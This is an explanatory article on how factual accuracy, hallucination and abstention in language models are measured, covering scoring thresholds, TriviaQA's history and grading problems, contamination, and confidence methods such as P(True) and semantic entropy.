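# How factual accuracy and abstention are measured in language models: trivia questions, biographies and plot summaries

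## Accuracy, hallucination and abstention: the basic measures

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word using probabilities it computes from the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look things up. Sometimes the reply is fluent, specific and false, which researchers call a hallucination. A model can also decline to answer, for instance with "I don't know", which is usually called abstention.

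To measure accuracy and abstention, researchers ask a model many questions whose answers they already know. Most of these tests are closed-book, meaning the model gets no documents or web search and can draw only on what it learned in training. Scoring involves several choices, and two scorers who make different reasonable choices can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### How a model comes to answer what it does not know

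Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions with good replies, to teach it to answer questions rather than just continue the text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second model trained to score responses.

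OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language. With enough text it learns to spell, because spelling follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. The model does learn that a date comes after the words "was born on", so it writes a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

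Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining.

### False about the world, or false to a document

The word "hallucination" has two common meanings. It became established in work on summarisation and translation, where it meant text that the source document did not support. Once models began to answer open questions without a source document, many researchers extended the word to cover factual errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this shift.

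In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucination from failures of factuality. Suppose a user provides a document that says the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but contradicts its source, so Bang and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination. If a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Games and answers "Tokyo", they count the answer as a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, because it is false but consistent with the training text.

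Closed-book trivia questions and biographies mostly test whether a model makes false claims about the world, and "hallucination" refers to such claims from here on. Bang and colleagues have a fair point that the remedy depends on the cause, since a model with out-of-date knowledge needs new information and one that invents things needs to learn to abstain. However, knowing the cause does not help a person who has just received a wrong date.

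In practice, testers compare each reply with a stored reference answer rather than checking it against the world. They often use a model judge, a second language model that does the grading. The document-based meaning of hallucination can then apply again, with the reference answer as the document. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two criteria that can disagree, for example when the reference is "Paris" and the reply is "Paris, from 26 July to 11 August 2024". Under "reference faithfulness", an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support, so this reply is a hallucination even though its dates are true. Under "factual correctness", an answer is a hallucination only if some claim in it contradicts the reference or is a specific claim, such as a name or a number, that is untrue,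 so this reply is not a hallucination.

Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers for factual correctness. Automated graders agreed with that person much less than a second person did. Rewriting the graders' instructions to ask for factual correctness improved agreement for most combinations of grader and answering model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that cruder graders, which look for an exact match, may also mark a reply wrong only because the list of accepted answers lacks a valid alternative name.

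### Three outcomes and four measures

Most tests sort replies into three groups: correct, wrong and abstained. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) illustrate these groups with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also wrong, because the addition contradicts the correct answer even when hedged. "I don't know" and advice to search the internet both count as abstentions. The researchers read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with the model used as a judge on only two.

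The borders between grades are still somewhat arbitrary. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for a reply like "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. A reply that begins "I would guess" doesn't clearly fit any grade in either scheme.

Four measures follow from the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions, including abstentions, that the model answers correctly. The attempt rate is the share of questions that it answers, whether correctly or not. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline a case, call this coverage. Precision on attempted questions is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

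In a hypothetical example, two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% |
| Attempt rate | answered ÷ all questions | 100 ÷ 100 = 100% | 65 ÷ 100 = 65% |
| Precision on attempted questions | correct ÷ answered | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 55 ÷ 65 = 85% |
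| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 40 ÷ 40 = 100% | 10 ÷ 45 = 22% |

Model A scores five points higher on accuracy, but model B does much better on precision and hallucination rate. Real models can show the same pattern. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy on SimpleQA, the question set that Wei and colleagues built, would rank OpenAI's o4-mini above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

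The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining when it fails to produce the right one. The rate excludes correct answers, so a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%. Precision is a better measure for a user who wants to know how often a reply will be false.

Papers also use the same name for different fractions, so their figures can't be compared without checking the denominators. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives the two models above rates of 26% and 75%; with the denominator in the table, the rates are 33% and 99%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, uses the denominator in the table, and so do Jackson and colleagues, who count partially correct answers among the responses that were not correct. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*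 (2026) counts a correct abstention towards accuracy and defines a hallucination as any answer to a question on which the model should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model should abstain on all 100 questions, so even a true answer would count as a hallucination.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more, even on questions it would have got right. If it abstains on every question, its hallucination rate and accuracy are both zero, so a low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests knowledge about people, places and other entities. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a description that matched the entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of its responses and Gemma in 59%, because Llama abstained far more often. Three other models, including GPT-5-Mini, declined about half the questions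 or more, which *KGHaluBench* counts as a fault.

### When answering pays

Whether model A or model B did better depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a test gives *r* points for a correct answer, takes away *w* points for a wrong one and gives *a* points for abstaining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w* = *p*(*r* + *w*) − *w*

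Abstaining earns *a* for certain. Answering is therefore better on average when *p*(*r* + *w*) − *w* is greater than *a*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*a* + *w*) / (*r* + *w*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. (The step assumes that *r* + *w* is positive, as it is on any test where a right answer beats a wrong one.)

Plain accuracy scoring has *r* = 1, *w* = 0 and *a* = 0, which puts the threshold at 0 / 1 = 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than an abstention. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10". That guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

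If an error instead loses one point, while a correct answer earns one and an abstention earns none, the threshold for answering is 50% confidence, and the birthday guess loses almost a full point on average. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly prints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer to get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining instead of taking points away for errors. If an abstention earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, the formula again gives 75%.

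Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace this reasoning to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, which assigned a fixed penalty to rejecting a doubtful case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a smaller amount γ for a rejection, the machine should answer when its chance of error is at most γ. This is the threshold above with *r* = 0, *w* = 1 and *a* = −γ, except at a tie, where both choices have the same expected penalty.

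Suppose models A and B give identical answers to the 65 questions B attempts, and differ only in that B abstains on the other 35. A must then have got 5 of those 35 right and 30 wrong, a success rate of one in seven. With a penalty of *w* per error, A scores 60 − 40*w* and B scores 55 − 10*w*, so B moves ahead once *w* exceeds 1/6, which corresponds to a threshold of one in seven. B therefore outscores A on any test whose threshold is higher than A's success rate on the questions B skipped. With a full point off for each error, A scores 20 and B scores 45.

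B did lose five correct answers by abstaining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures good and bad abstentions separately. Its abstention rate is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and its over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. If A's results show which questions are answerable, B abstained on 30 of the 40 unanswerable questions (75%) and 5 of the 60 answerable ones (8%). The overall attempt rate of 65% does not show this difference, because a model that abstained on 35 questions at random would have the same rate.

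A threshold is only useful to a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 75% confidence, about 75% are correct. Wei and colleagues measure confidence either by asking the model for a percentage or by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer comes up. Poor calibration can lower a model's score. For example, a model that is 80% confident but right only 40% of the time will answer when the threshold is 50%, and with a one-point penalty for wrong answers it loses 0.2 points per question on average.

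A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly but is perfectly calibrated because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

### Long answers

The measures above apply to a single question with a single answer. A request for a biography produces dozens of statements, some true and some false, so the three outcomes can't classify the whole text. Graders could mark it wrong for a single error, but that would be harsh. If a biography makes 20 independent statements and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. It makes more sense to measure how much of the text is wrong. The common method is to split the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check them separately.

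A model can also abstain from part of an answer, by leaving out a doubtful date or by writing "in autumn" instead of "on 30 September". The threshold for abstaining then applies to each detail separately. Suppose a biography has 16 true statements and 4 false ones, so it is 80% true. If the model drops the six statements it is least sure of, and three of them are false, the new text has 13 true statements and one false one. It is now 93% true, but the reader has lost three true facts.

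A trivia test has a fixed number of questions, so abstentions still count toward the total when accuracy is calculated. In a biography, the number of statements depends on what the model writes, and omitted details are not counted. Scoring only the share of statements that are true (factual precision) therefore ranks a two-line biography with no errors above a full-page biography with one error. To account for omissions, evaluators must also decide what the text should contain and measure how much of it is there (factual recall).

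## TriviaQA as a test of what a model remembers

TriviaQA is one of the most widely used sets of questions for closed-book tests, but its makers designed it for something else. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, wanted to test reading comprehension, which here means finding the answer to a question in documents that come with it. They collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and dropped the shortest questions, which tended to be too simple or too vague. One that remained asks which 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. (The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.)

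The researchers looked for documents only after they had the questions. They searched Bing for each question and saved the top pages, excluding trivia sites. They added Wikipedia articles on the people, places and things the question mentioned, then threw out every document that did not contain the answer. This left 95,956 question-answer pairs.

TriviaQA could later be used as a closed-book test because its questions were written before they were paired with documents. Quiz writers wrote them for people who had no documents, so the questions make sense on their own. For SQuAD, another reading test of the time, people wrote questions about a paragraph in front of them, and some of those questions make no sense without it. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) gives the example of a question about how many phyla "the 2007 study" reclassified.

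Many answers have more than one name. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For answers like these, Joshi and colleagues also accept the alternative names, or aliases, that Wikipedia records. A question has about 14 accepted names on average. If the answer is a number or a free-form phrase, they accept only the quiz site's answer.

The best program Joshi and colleagues tried in 2017 got 40% right, compared with about 80% for a person. The person could read the documents and was told to abstain if the necessary facts were missing, so the 80% mostly measures how often the documents contained the answer, not how much trivia people know. Joshi and colleagues mention that programs could also be given some documents that lack the answer and have to decide whether to abstain, but they left that to future work.

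### From open book to closed book

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, turned TriviaQA into a closed-book test by leaving out the documents. They fine-tuned models from Google's T5 family on TriviaQA's training questions and tested them on others. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered 24% correctly, and the largest, with 11 billion, answered 42%. Extra pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 51%.

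Those figures are for TriviaQA's public development set, which most papers use. On the official test set, whose answers are private, the same 11-billion-parameter model got 60.5%. The official set may be easier because every question in it comes with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. Two papers' scores can therefore differ by nearly ten points just because they used different questions.

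*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, also dropped the fine-tuning. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly from the question alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so they probably helped by showing what a reply should look like.

Three later measurements are available, the most recent from 2026. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, put 1,938 TriviaQA questions to GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) reports a score for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Estienne and colleagues used 455 questions they had checked by hand to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

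| Model | Source | Automatic grading | Grading by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, extra pretraining | Roberts and colleagues | 60.5% | – |
| GPT-3, several examples | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 71.2% | – |
| GPT-4 | Wang and colleagues | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Mixture-of-Memories* | 65.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estienne and colleagues | 92.5% | 95.6% |

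The rows use different selections of questions and different automatic graders, so small differences in score mean little. The overall rise is too large to be explained by these changes in questions and graders. Llama-3.1-8B comes within about six points of GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

### Grading one question four ways

In both rows that include human grading, people scored the model higher than the automatic grading did. Automatic grading can reject a correct answer that is not on its list of accepted names. Suppose a question asks where the Miami Dolphins play their home games, and the stored answer is "Sun Life Stadium". Si and colleagues list five aliases for it from Freebase, a database of facts: Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park, Pro Player Stadium, Dolphins Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. The stadium is now called Hard Rock Stadium, which is not on their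 list, so an answer with the current name would be marked wrong.

The grader first normalises the reply and the accepted answers. It puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The Sun Life Stadium." becomes "sun life stadium". It can then compare them in several ways:

- Exact match requires the whole reply to be identical to an accepted answer. The grader may accept just one answer or any alias.
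- Containment requires only that an accepted answer appears somewhere in the reply. *Return of EM* (2024) calls this "soft" exact match.
- A model judge reads the question, the accepted answers and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct.

| Reply | Exact match, one answer | Exact match, aliases | Containment, aliases | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Sun Life Stadium." | correct | correct | correct | correct |
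| "Joe Robbie Stadium" | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| "They play at Joe Robbie Stadium in Miami Gardens." | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
| "Hard Rock Stadium" | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct, if the judge knows the new name |
| "The Orange Bowl, not Sun Life Stadium" | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |

The judge column shows the grades a judge would give if it graded correctly. Only the last reply is false. Exact match with one answer accepts one of the four good replies, and adding aliases brings that to two. Containment accepts three of the good replies, but it also accepts the false one because it contains the words "Sun Life Stadium".

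Some papers also report F1, a score that gives partial credit for shared words. Joshi and colleagues mention a program that answered "Napoleonic" where the stored answer was "Napoleonic Wars", a reply that scores zero on exact match. The reply's only word is in the stored answer (a precision of 1) and half of the stored answer's words are in the reply (a recall of ½), so F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½), or about 0.67.

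### What the graders get wrong

Si and colleagues measured the effect of aliases on TriviaQA scores, using a system that looks up answers in Wikipedia. The system scored 49.9% when the grader accepted one answer per question and 54.7% when it also accepted aliases. Accepting more answers can only raise a score, and accepting every possible string would give 100%, so they read 50 of the replies that were marked correct only after aliases were added. They judged all 50 to be correct. Aliases can still lead a grader to accept a wrong answer when a question is about a name. For example, one SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and the alias list for the stored answer, "the people's club", includes "Everton F. C."

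Even a good list of accepted answers leaves out some correct ones. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers that had been marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries with far fewer accepted names per question than TriviaQA. Twenty differed from the stored answer only in phrasing, and another 20 were correct but missing from the list. Seventeen were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing which date or article they referred to. The remaining 93, or 62%, were actually wrong. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), human raters accepted about 30% of the answers that had failed to match the list.

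Wang and colleagues made a larger comparison. They graded the replies of five systems by hand, on the 1,938 TriviaQA questions and on 3,020 from Natural Questions. They then graded the same replies automatically, using exact match for an older system that gives short answers and containment for the four others. On TriviaQA, the automatic score was 7 to 8 points too low for every system, so the ranking stayed the same. On Natural Questions, it was 10 to 17 points too low, and two systems swapped places. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4 a hand-graded TriviaQA score of 86.8% instead of 90.2%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The TriviaQA ranking is the same with either set of figures.)

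GPT-3.5 was also tested as a judge. On Natural Questions, it agreed with the human grade for 94% of the older system's short answers but only 70% of Bing Chat's long replies. For those long replies, checking whether the text contained an accepted answer matched the human grade 82% of the time. In one case, GPT-3.5 marked as correct a reply that named Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, when the accepted answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

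Judges have improved since then, and Wei and colleagues hardly ever disagreed with theirs on SimpleQA. But on TriviaQA, Estienne and colleagues still found enough judging mistakes in 2026 that they graded replies by hand. They took a random sample of questions and removed those with garbled wording, nonsensical stored answers or answers that had changed over time, such as the last British man to reach a Grand Slam singles final. For 256 of the remaining 455 questions, every model's reply contained an accepted answer, and the researchers read the replies to the other 199.

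They compared the results with an automatic method that checks for containment first and uses Gemini 3 Flash to grade the rest. That method gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an error rate of 7.5%, or about 34 questions. Hand grading gave 4.4%, or about 20, so around two in five of the model's apparent errors were grading mistakes. The gap in percentage points was larger for Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, whose error rate fell from 36.9% to 23.7%. It ranked last of seven models under automatic grading and fifth under hand grading. The constant shortfall that Wang and colleagues saw on TriviaQA therefore can't be relied on.

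### Questions that a model has seen before

A correct answer does not show how the model learned it. TriviaQA's questions were split at random into a training set and test sets, and quiz sites often ask about the same things, so the sets overlap. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) found that 71.7% of the test answers also appear as answers in the training set. Of 1,000 test questions checked by hand, 33.6% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. Across the three datasets studied, most of these pairs differed by only a word or two.

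They fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on the training questions and tested it closed-book. It got 26.7% of the TriviaQA test questions right overall, but the score varied greatly with the kind of overlap:

| Test questions | BART's score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase in the training set | 67.3% |
| New question, answer in the training set | 16.3% |
| New question, answer not in the training set | 0.8% |

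A much simpler program that copies the answer to the most similar training question scored 28.9%. BART had apparently learned little it could use beyond the training questions. Questions with no overlap with the training set are probably harder anyway, because common answers such as countries and public figures tend to appear in that set. No comparable TriviaQA result exists for T5, but on Natural Questions the 11-billion-parameter version got 77.2% of the repeated questions right and 9.4% of those with no overlap. Some of the early closed-book scores therefore reflect what the models learned from fine-tuning.

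GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on TriviaQA, but a model's pretraining text can also contain test questions, which researchers call contamination. This is possible with TriviaQA because its questions came from public websites, and Joshi and colleagues had to filter trivia sites out of their own search results. It is hard to find out how often this happened for a given model because many developers, including OpenAI for GPT-3, do not publish their training text. Roberts and colleagues recommended using the official test set, whose answers are private, but that does not help if the training text includes the original quiz pages.

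Contamination is less of a problem for TriviaQA than for a test of reasoning, because a model that learned who wrote a novel from a quiz page still knows who wrote it. But the model's score will overstate how well it would do on facts that no quiz has covered.

### Common facts and rare ones

Models are also more likely to answer a question correctly when the fact appears often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used models whose pretraining text is public and counted the documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they would count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more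 than 55% when there were around 10,000.

The document count is rough. The researchers read 300 of the documents and found that a third contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% had some relevant information. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves, in which case frequency would not be the cause. However, people who answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts.

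Kandpal and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions at each level of frequency and deleted every document they had counted for those questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full text and another on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, the models differed little because both did badly. The second model also had less training overall, which could explain a little of the drop but not why it was concentrated on the common facts.

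Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, one of the training sets Kandpal and colleagues studied, so TriviaQA is a weak test of whether a model remembers obscure facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA to test those, using fixed templates to turn 16 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata into questions. Each question links to a Wikidata entry, so researchers can look up its subject's popularity without access to the training text. Kandpal and colleagues note that the PopQA team, working independently, also found that accuracy was closely tied to popularity.

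Larger models remember more facts. On TriviaQA questions with over 100,000 relevant documents in the training data, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports a large gap in factual knowledge between its larger and smaller models.

### What a TriviaQA score still tells us

TriviaQA remains useful for comparing small models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, tested small base models (models that have been pretrained but not fine-tuned) with the same prompts and graders. Their TriviaQA scores ranged from about 38% to about 70%. The grading problems described above are much too small to explain differences of that size, which reflect how many fairly well-known facts each model can recall.

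TriviaQA is much less useful for the strongest models. In the hand-graded results from Estienne and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6% right and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93.6%. With 455 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points due to chance, and switching from automatic to hand grading moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by three points. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. DeepSeek's best model, for example, scores 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA.

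A high score on TriviaQA also doesn't mean a model will do well on every kind of trivia. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave 30 open models multiple-choice quiz questions in several European languages. The models did well on science and encyclopedic topics but struggled with popular culture and recent events, and even the larger ones scored between 41% and 72% overall. On their weak topics, the models did about equally badly on easy and hard questions, whereas people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder.

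The usual TriviaQA score is plain accuracy, which doesn't measure abstention. Estienne and colleagues even asked the model for its "best guess", which discourages abstaining. To learn more from the same questions, researchers need to let the model decline to answer and count those replies separately, or record its confidence in each answer.

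## Reading a model's confidence on TriviaQA questions

A model that never writes "I don't know" still computes a probability for every word it writes, and these probabilities can help identify its wrong answers. If researchers can turn the probabilities into a confidence score, they can count the least confident answers as abstentions. The model then doesn't need extra training to abstain in words.

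A useful confidence score is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

The simplest score is the probability the model gave to the exact words of its answer. Estienne and colleagues found that this score had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.92 for four models on their hand-graded TriviaQA questions. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked less well, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

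### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a model's judgement of its own answers. They worked at Anthropic with pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a question, such as who was the third president of the United States, and take one answer from the model, such as "James Monroe".
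2. Give the model a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This is P(True).

On short-answer tasks, including TriviaQA, the method worked better when the second prompt also listed five answers that the model had given to the same question. In the example above, these answers are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. The list shows the model which other answers it might have given.

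P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but it was reasonably well calibrated with 20. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, probably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

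Results on TriviaQA have varied since then. Estienne and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.90 with a version of this method, while *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports only 0.67 for one model. The models, prompts and graders all differed.

### Training the model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before writing an answer, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question and graded them automatically. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, they put in the training data 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the labels. The best prediction for the question in this example is 20/30, or 67%.

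On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 for separating questions it knew from those it didn't, where a question counts as known if more than half the sampled answers are right. The predictions were also well calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.151. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

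The calibration did not carry over to other tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model fills in the missing word of a passage, the predictions were almost all too low and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than always predicting 50%. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training lowered the score to 0.108.

A model could do well at this by learning which questions are hard in general, without learning anything about itself. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pretraining text on the roughly 1,500 TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average prediction was about 47% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other did. The predictions therefore contain some information specific to the model, but the difference is small.

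The predictions also changed when the model was given a relevant document, although the training had included no documents. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, this rose to 78%, which would not have happened if the model were only estimating how difficult the question was in general.

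### Semantic entropy: sampling answers and comparing their meanings

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Models choose words partly at random, so a model that has no firm answer will often give a different one each time. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so comparing the exact words makes a model look less certain than it is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further:

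1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Put two answers in the same group if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If a share *p* of the samples falls in a group, that group adds −*p* ln *p* to the entropy. Take the TriviaQA question about the 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, and suppose that a model gives these ten answers:

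| Meaning | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guns of Navarone* | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| *Where Eagles Dare* | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| *The Longest Day* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all had different meanings. If the six correct answers came in three wordings, used three times, twice and once, counting each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 1.50, even though the model's confidence in the film would be unchanged.

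This is the "discrete" version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters that got about half of their TriviaQA questions right. Its ten sampled answers to a question had 1.9 different meanings on average when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the meanings. Farquhar and colleagues tested newer models on five datasets, including TriviaQA. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports a smaller advantage over exact-wording entropy on TriviaQA, with scores of 0.79 and 0.76.

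Grouping errors can make a model look unsure when it isn't. One model, asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. It also takes more compute than the other two methods because it needs ten extra answers to every question.

### From a score to an abstention

To turn a score into a rule for abstaining, someone has to choose a cut-off. The system gives the answers that score above the cut-off and replaces the rest with "I don't know". In this hypothetical example, a model has answered five questions, and each row shows what happens if the cut-off is just below that row's confidence:

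| Confidence | Answer | Attempt rate | Share of attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | correct | 40% | 0% |
| 80% | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 30% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Plotting the last column (the "risk") against the attempt rate (the "coverage") gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve, AURC, is roughly the average risk over all cut-offs. Here it is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5, or about 0.20, and lower is better. If both wrong answers had the lowest confidence, it would be 0.13. It could not reach zero, because the model got two questions wrong. AURC therefore reflects both how often the model is right and how well its confidence sorts its answers.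 (Farquhar and colleagues plot the accuracy of the remaining answers instead, so for their version of the area, higher is better.)

AUROC measures only how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its incorrect ones. Estienne and colleagues warn against using it to compare models that gave different answers, because one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than another's.

### Confidence that means something as a probability

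Estienne and colleagues also object to AURC because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If every confidence in the table were halved, the AURC would still be 0.20 and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the top answer's confidence would fall to 47.5%, so a user who accepts only answers with at least 50% confidence would get none. An overconfident model causes the opposite problem, since its users accept answers they should have rejected.

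Their replacement is a family of measures, ECUAS ("expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems"). ECUAS applies Chow's rule to the model's stated confidence, so a user accepts an answer if its stated chance of being wrong is at most γ, the cost of abstaining when an error costs 1. Users have different values of γ, so ECUAS combines the costs over all values between 0 and 1. The setting *n* controls which values of γ count most.

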